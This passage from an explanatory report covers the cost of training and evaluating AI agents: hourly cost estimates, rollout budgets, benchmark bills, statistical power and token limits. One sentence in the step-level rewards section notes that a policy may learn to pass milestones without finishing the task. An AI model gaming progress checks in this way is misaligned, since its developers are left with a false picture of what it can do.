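The cost of useful data grows roughly in line with task length for tasks up to about twice the horizon. At eight times the horizon, almost all rollouts fail and the cost is 257 times as high.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

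Time horizons are a measure of what agents can do, not of what the work costs. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), tried to estimate how much agents cost per hour of human work:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's horizon / length of the horizon

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model to determine whether longer tasks make experiments more expensive, because METR keeps running a model until its performance levels off and often spends more than necessary. He instead used a METR chart that plots several models' time horizons against spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1.

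For each model, Ord found the point on its curve with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the model's sweet spot. Beyond it, extra spending raises the horizon less than proportionally. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending raises the horizon by only 1%.

At their sweet spots, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher when models worked close to their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

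Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some of the growth in horizons comes from spending that companies can't sustain. If so, an agent may be able to do a task long before anyone can afford to use it for that task.

Ord cautions that the chart covers few models, that he didn't calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1. Those models' true costs could be several times lower than estimated, which matters because o3 and GPT-5 account for much of the apparent rise.

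### A reply based on individual runs

A reply posted on LessWrong in 2026 uses METR's records of individual runs and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author estimated the cost of each run from its token count and the model's prices, then divided that by METR's estimate of what a person would cost. The comparison covered each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. Recent frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and the ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

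The author also calculated the length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate on a limited budget. When spending was capped at between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a human would be paid for the task, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. Rising spending relative to human pay therefore can't explain most of the growth in horizons.

The two analyses disagree largely because of how Ord used METR's chart. Each amount on the chart is the most a model may spend on any one task, and METR counts a run that needs more as a failure. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so a success on a ten-hour task raises the estimate even if the horizon is only two hours.

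For GPT-5, raising the spending limit above $10 mostly helped with tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which increased its estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 3.5 hours. Ord's method divides a limit large enough for these long tasks by the much shorter horizon. Suppose a model needs $20 for a four-hour task, or $5 an hour. If its horizon is 1.6 hours, Ord's method divides $20 by 1.6 and gives $12.50 an hour. Most tasks also cost far less than the limit. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. According to the reply, the overestimate ranges across models from 9 to 64 times the median cost, which is enough to distort the trend as well.

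The reply has the better evidence on whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people, because it uses the actual runs and covers more models. But the 3% figure leaves out failed runs, which researchers also have to pay for. At a success rate of 50%, there is one failure for every success. If failures cost the same as successes, the cost per success is 6% of human pay, and if they cost five times as much, it is 18%. Including failures raised the median noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. A median also doesn't show how expensive the most expensive runs are, and these can account for much of a total bill.

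The ratio also depends on some uncertain inputs. METR's records don't separate input from output tokens, so the author assumed equal numbers of each. METR also believes its estimates of human time are probably too high for an expert who already knows the project, so agents may cost more than 3% of what that expert would. These problems affect the level of the ratio more than its trend, unless they have changed over time.

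Ord's analysis is more useful for someone who needs to know how well a model can perform with a very large budget. METR's chart shows strongly diminishing returns near each model's limit. A researcher who wants to measure that limit must continue runs well into the expensive part of the curve, even if most successful runs are cheap.

### Doing larger tasks or spending more on the same task

Greenblatt's comparison with human labor separates two reasons why an agent's bill can rise.

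Suppose a model completes a one-hour task for $4, when a person would cost $120. Its successor could differ in either of these ways:

- It completes an eight-hour task for $32. The bill is eight times as high, but the cost is still 3.3% of human pay. Greenblatt would call this doing a larger task.
- It completes a two-hour task for $32. The cost has risen to 13% of human pay, so part of the improvement came from heavier spending.

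A company can't repeat the second kind of improvement many times. After two more steps at the same rate, the model could do an eight-hour task, but it would cost $2,048, more than twice the $960 a person would cost. The first kind can continue for much longer because the savings relative to human labor stay the same.

Greenblatt expects a model's spending to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then to rise faster as the task approaches the limit of the model's ability. Better models have a higher limit, and he suspected that most progress in 2025 came from raising it, with exceptions such as some of the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated this argument with made-up curves rather than data, but the reply to Ord provides evidence for it.

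A commenter objected that real engineering work often involves working out what the task is. An agent that lacks the context to rule out bad approaches may explore many more of them as the task gets longer, so its cost could grow faster than a person's. This wouldn't show up in METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Open-ended research is more like the work the commenter described.

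### The bill for a longer experiment

At 3% of $120, an agent costs $3.60 per hour of human work. If the ratio stays constant, the cost of a rollout is proportional to the length of the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

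| Task length | Human cost | One rollout | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | $1,800 |
| 27 hours | $3,240 | $97 | $50,000 |
| 270 hours | $32,400 | $972 | $498,000 |

Training a model like R1-Zero takes a batch of 512 rollouts for each step. A company might gladly pay $972 for work that would otherwise cost $32,400, but nobody would have hired people to do the same task 512 times.

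Falling prices seem to offer a way out. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If tasks become ten times as long and inference becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper, the cost of a rollout stays the same or doubles. Roodman's faster estimate of 13-fold would make it fall by about a quarter. These calculations rely on several assumptions:

- Experiments move to longer tasks as quickly as horizons grow.
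- The number of tokens in a rollout grows in proportion to the length of the task.
- The fall in fixed-capability prices applies to the model in the experiment.

The last assumption is the weakest. Most of the savings come from switching to cheaper models, which still fail at most tasks at this year's longest horizon. Zhu found that new models launch at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Among models with benchmark scores, the average posted price per token rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. If prices for the newest models follow the same trend, ten times as many tokens will cost about ten times as much.

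The 3% ratio already includes the effect of any price cuts on frontier models. If the ratio stays constant as horizons grow tenfold, the cost of a rollout at the horizon also grows tenfold. Dividing that increase by the price decline would count the same savings twice.

The measured price declines may not apply to long tasks, because the benchmarks Roodman and Bye used don't require the model to carry a growing context through hundreds of tool calls. One reader of their article expects the price of finished, open-ended work to fall much more slowly, since that price includes retries, scaffolding and checking.

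Falling prices make rollouts cheaper for groups that don't move to longer tasks. If a 27-hour rollout costs $97 today and the price falls 5- to 10-fold, the same task will cost $10 to $19 next year. But a group that moves to 270-hour tasks will pay $972 per rollout. If its compute spending grows fourfold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's does, the group could afford about 40% as many rollouts as before.

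### How quickly experiments will lengthen

METR's doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. If a doubling time of 3.6 months were off by 10%, time horizons would grow between about 8- and 13-fold a year. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

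A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cost trend measured while time horizons were rising from 2 to 30 minutes may not continue on longer tasks.

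Research work may also lengthen much more slowly than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. The ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the average experiment will become ten times longer each year. The tenfold rate is closer to an upper estimate, for groups that always train or test models at the limit of the models' abilities.

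### Training on shorter tasks

Developers can avoid some of the cost of training on long tasks if a policy learns skills on short tasks and applies them to long ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested this with Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation, mostly using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. A Sudoku task is easy to lengthen without changing its rules, because a puzzle with more empty cells takes more steps.

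Longer tasks made training unstable and sometimes caused it to collapse. A policy that takes more steps has more chances to make mistakes, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which steps were responsible. Letting the policy bundle several steps into one action, or giving it subgoals, improved the results. Policies trained on shorter tasks could often solve longer ones without further training. Shorter tasks can therefore save money both by making each rollout cheaper and by preventing failed runs. However, the model and the puzzles were small, so the result may not apply to a frontier model on a task that lasts for days.

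*h1* (2025) makes long tasks by linking simple problems into a chain in which later steps depend on earlier answers, and scores only the final result. Training starts with short chains and lengthens them as the policy improves. If a policy solves each problem 80% of the time, it completes a chain of 3 about half the time but a chain of 20 only about 1% of the time. Starting with chains of 3 therefore produces far more groups that contain both successes and failures, and the rollouts are much shorter.

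Chaining short tasks together saves the expense of collecting long ones, though the later rollouts are still long. Chains also leave out much of what makes real projects hard, such as deciding which problem to work on next. The h1 paper reports that its method let reinforcement learning continue for much longer before progress leveled off.

*KLong* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prepares a model for extremely long tasks by first training it on thousands of rollouts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated. It splits each rollout into overlapping pieces that keep the beginning of the context and cut off the end. The model then goes through reinforcement learning in progressive stages. The first step, like other forms of distillation, requires a model that can already do the tasks.

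### Midpoints, compression and step-level rewards

A training system can also start rollouts from a saved midpoint. If a task takes an agent ten hours, eight complete rollouts take 80 agent-hours. If the system instead runs the first eight hours once, saves the context and the sandbox, and then runs the last two hours eight times, it needs only 8 + 8 × 2 = 24 agent-hours. But the policy then trains on only the end of the task. It also starts from a situation that an older policy or another model created, which the current policy might never have reached.

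Context compression gives the model less to read by periodically replacing the agent's older context with a summary. In the example with 100 turns, if the agent shrinks its context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000, the context averages about 30,000 tokens instead of 101,000. The engine then reads less than a third as much cache for each new token. The average also stops growing as the task gets longer, so the total cost becomes roughly proportional to the number of turns.

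A summary can leave out a detail that the agent needs hours later, so a policy has to learn what to keep. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) describes how General Reasoning uses reinforcement learning to improve these summaries for tasks that may take billions of tokens. The company also trains a value model, because final scores are rare on these tasks.

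Step-level rewards deal with rare scores more directly by grading progress during the rollout. If eight rollouts all fail a task but pass between two and seven of its ten milestones, the policy can still learn from the differences. But someone has to define the milestones, and a policy may learn to pass them without getting closer to finishing the task. The h1 paper argues that step-level supervision doesn't scale easily, which is one reason its method scores only final answers.

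### Working beyond the training length

All the savings from short training tasks depend on whether a policy can keep making progress for longer than it did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this ability compute extrapolation. Suppose a model's reasoning never exceeds 100,000 tokens during training. If a million tokens give no better results than 100,000, the model has no compute extrapolation. If its performance keeps improving up to two million tokens, it benefits from reasoning 20 times as long as in training.

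A few unusually long rollouts could make the training maximum misleading, so Tillman measures from a level N, set so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. He describes a model by how far beyond N it keeps improving and how quickly it improves there compared with the earlier trend.

Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 couldn't do this, and that AI companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its progress. People outside the companies can rarely measure it because they don't know how much compute the models used per task in training.

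If compute extrapolation keeps improving, the cost of training rollouts could grow much more slowly than time horizons. A developer could train a model on hour-long tasks and use it on week-long ones. The cost of testing would still grow with time horizons, because the developer would have to run week-long tasks to find out whether the model could do them.

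## What it costs to evaluate agents

Running an agent once through a benchmark usually costs tens to hundreds of dollars, and occasionally thousands. Measuring a small difference between two agents takes many more rollouts, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars on the longest current tests. That is affordable for a frontier developer but not for most outside researchers.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

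The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, publishes unusually detailed cost data. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 rollouts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each, and used 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 each.

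HAL runs every agent through the same software, which records how many tokens each agent uses and what they cost. The software spreads rollouts across hundreds of virtual machines, so an evaluation takes hours instead of weeks but uses just as many tokens. The researchers tried at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of model and scaffold only once.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used HAL's records to work out the cost of one run, meaning one agent attempting every task in a benchmark:

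| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software bugs) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

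Token prices explain much of the spread. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much for reading and almost 190 times as much for writing. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project cost.

### How scaffolds change the bill

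On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

HAL also ran the same models in different scaffolds, which is a fairer test. A general-purpose scaffold cost less than one built for the benchmark in 20 of 24 comparisons. It was also less accurate in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 study, Exgentic, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations.

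Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. In 21 of 36 HAL comparisons, raising a model's reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. To find the best a model can do, an evaluator therefore has to pay for runs with several scaffolds and settings.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Static tests, in which a model answers each question once without tools, are easy to shorten. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the compute for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, an exam with 14,000 questions, to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. This works because thousands of short questions contain a lot of repetition, so a few are enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

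Agent benchmarks have much less repetition to remove. Most have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and a 50-task benchmark can't be cut by a factor of 100. Success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across benchmarks. A shortened benchmark also has to work for new scaffolds, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard for an agent.

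Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the information one attempt gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 5%, so an attempt at the harder task gives about a fifth as much information.

The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, making benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times. Agent rankings on the shortened benchmarks stayed close to those on the full ones, with an average rank correlation of about 0.94. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less accurate, especially for unfamiliar scaffolds.

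The method has other limits. It requires first running 5 to 10 agents on the full benchmark, or about 15 for stable results. It failed on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, because only 4 of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. It also drops the hardest tasks, which is a serious problem when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a new capability would appear first on tasks that earlier models failed.

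Evaluators can instead keep every task and stop running attempts once the result is precise enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has released a tool for this. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of planned attempts without changing the scores. However, those tests used static benchmarks such as MATH, with many repeats planned for each question, so the tool would save far fewer attempts for an evaluator who can afford only five rollouts per task.

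### Tests in which the agent trains models

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can do machine-learning research, so the agent needs GPUs of its own. In OpenAI's MLE-Bench, an agent has 24 hours on one GPU for each of 75 past data-science competitions, so a single pass takes 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours.

Hugging Face prices those hours at $2,700, assuming $1.50 per hour for the A10, an older and cheaper chip than the H100. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brought the total to about $5,500. Testing six models three times each would cost about $99,000.

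Cheaper inference helps less here, because the GPU time for the agent's own experiments would cost the same. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the cost of a pass would fall from $5,500 to about $3,000. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, also has GPU costs that cheaper tokens wouldn't reduce, and it uses more expensive hardware. One pass takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours.

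Nobody has found a general way to shorten these tests. An evaluator can give the agent less GPU time, but the test then measures how well the agent runs smaller experiments.

### Bills for current models

HAL's costs are based on September 2025 prices, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The most expensive GAIA run cost $2,829, but Princeton University's live *HAL* leaderboard later listed a Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that scored 74.5% for $178. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% for $412, while Opus 4.5 in a newer scaffold scored 77.8% for $87. The researchers raised the Opus 4.5 score to 95.5% after correcting the grading by hand, and declared the benchmark solved.

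Old tests get cheaper but stop being useful for the newest models. The harder tests that replace them take much longer. AISI's hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that an agent has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has strong defenses and no planted way in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the costs:

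| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 91 times HAL's average cost per rollout, mainly because breaking into a network is a much longer task than most of HAL's.

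If the mean cost per run was close to the median, the 23 successful runs cost around $6,700 in total. Designing, building and securing the network took AISI five months and almost certainly cost more. When models solve a test the first time they try it, making the test may cost more than running it.

### The price of certainty

A single run can't reliably show whether one agent is slightly better than another, because chance affects every rollout. To plan a comparison, an evaluator chooses how often to accept each kind of mistake. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power). The number of independent rollouts needed for each version of the agent is then about

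n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two success rates and p is their average. The values 1.96 and 0.842 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen error rates. For a rise from 50% to 55%, p is 0.525 and d is 0.05, so each version needs about 1,570 rollouts.

| Rise to detect | Rollouts per version | Cost at $1.84 each | Cost at $168 each |
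|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 94 | $170 | $15,800 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 | $720 | $65,500 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,570 | $2,900 | $264,000 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | $18,000 | $1.65 million |

These costs are for one version, so comparing two new versions costs twice as much. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so the last column is for a hypothetical test that has the same cost per rollout but which the model passes about half the time.

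The rollouts also have to be independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks, so 1,570 rollouts would mean about 31 attempts at each. How useful those repeats are depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Suppose an agent always solves a third of 50 tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time. Chance affects only the last third, so an evaluator needs only about 520 rollouts per version to detect a five-point rise across the 50 tasks, but the result would apply only to those tasks. To find out whether the agent has improved at fixing software in general, the evaluator needs more tasks, however many times the agent repeats the original 50.

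Some questions need far fewer rollouts. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and one success would have been enough to show that it can. The 12 attempts are less informative about how often it would succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time.

Reliability is more expensive to measure than capability. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of customer-service tasks in a single run but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running all of HAL's combinations eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

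### Repeated tests of checkpoints

Developers also test models during training. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in total. Hugging Face cites an analysis which found that running a standard set of tests on every checkpoint could cost more than pretraining the models. That analysis covered static tests on small models, and agent tests cost far more per task.

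Comparing 20 checkpoints and detecting five-point differences takes 31,400 rollouts, which would cost about $58,000 at $1.84 each or $5.3 million at $168. With 20 comparisons at 5% significance, about one apparent difference should be due to chance. A strict correction for this nearly doubles the number of rollouts needed.

In practice, evaluators use much smaller samples. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The success rate doubled, but two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would show a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Confirming a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 43 attempts with each checkpoint.

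AISI can learn more from each attempt by recording how many of the network's 32 steps the agent completes. This separates an agent that almost finished from one that barely started, so a comparison may need fewer attempts.

### Choosing a token budget

An evaluator also has to decide how long to let an agent keep trying. If the agent's score stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, the evaluator could stop there. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for such limits by giving six models much larger token budgets than usual. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

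| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
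| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro nearly have a natural stopping point. TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the larger budget was only 1.4 times the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems.

On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, raising the limit from 10 million to 20 million tokens gains those points by letting each rollout use up to 10 million more tokens. Raising it from 160 million to 320 million adds the same 3 points but can take up to 160 million more tokens per rollout. The evaluator can never be sure that a larger budget wouldn't raise the success rate further.

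A low token limit can change the conclusion of an evaluation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that current frontier models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they have the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 14 hours. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. If an agent's score is still rising at the limit, it is therefore only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

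The problem is worse for models that keep improving far beyond the compute they used per task in training. Tillman believes that such models often have no absolute ceiling, or a ceiling thousands of times higher than their training level, and that this makes tests for dangerous capabilities much harder. Running more attempts may not reveal a ceiling either. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a researcher who worked on RE-Bench recalls that the team expected scores to level off as it collected more samples, but the scores kept rising.

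So the evaluator has to choose a spending limit for some other reason. METR discusses comparing agents at a fixed budget or against the cost of paying a person to do the same work. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, so at $120 an hour, a limit based on human pay would be $2,400 per attempt, or up to $24,000 for ten. For a dangerous capability, the sensible limit is what a plausible attacker could spend. That may be a few hundred dollars for a lone criminal and millions for a government, and each sum buys more capability as prices fall.

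McFadyen and colleagues avoid separate runs for each token budget by recording how many tokens each rollout had used when it first succeeded. One set of long rollouts therefore gives the score at every smaller budget too. The long rollouts are still expensive. The team's main experiment had about 23,900 rollouts, only slightly more than HAL's, but its limits allowed up to 329 billion tokens, about 130 times HAL's total. Actual use was lower because many rollouts ended early.

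### The burden on developers

Most of these sums are small for a frontier developer. Hugging Face calls evaluation "a rounding error" compared with training runs that cost $50 million to $100 million. The $264,000 test would add between 0.3% and 0.5% to the cost of such a run. A developer also pays only the cost of running its own chips, which should be less than the list price.

Testing every checkpoint to that standard would be harder to dismiss, since $5.3 million is 5% to 10% of the same training budget. But a developer has no need to do it, because cheap early tests can eliminate most candidates. For example, it could test 20 checkpoints in three rounds:

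1. Run 100 rollouts with each of the 20, for a total of 2,000.
2. Run 300 more with each of the best five, for 1,500.
3. Run 1,170 more with each of the best two, for 2,340.

The finalists each get 1,570 rollouts, and the total is 5,840 instead of 31,400. At $168 per rollout, the cost falls from $5.3 million to about $980,000. The first round is good at removing checkpoints that are much worse, but it can't reliably separate close ones. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 55% would score below one at 50% about a quarter of the time. The developer might lose the best checkpoint, though usually to one almost as good.

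Screening works less well when the developer is looking for a rare danger instead of the best model. A capability that appears in 1% of rollouts will be absent from 100 rollouts about 37% of the time. It may also appear only with a large token budget, which a small early test wouldn't provide.

### The burden on outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't have training budgets that make these costs small by comparison. HAL's entire $40,000 would pay for 238 rollouts at $168 each. Splitting those rollouts between two versions of an agent would be enough to detect a difference of about 18 points, but not one of 5 or 10. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

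Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. OpenAI and Google gave HAL free credits to test their models, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with the safeguards turned off. Academic researchers rarely get that kind of access, so they usually can't test checkpoints.

Sharing results would reduce these costs. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay for nearly the same runs, because most publish only a final score. If evaluators published a full record of each rollout, including the model, scaffold, settings and cost, others could add to the existing rollouts instead of starting again. Using each result in two studies would halve the cost per study, about as much as Ndzomga's filter saves, while keeping the hardest tasks in the test.
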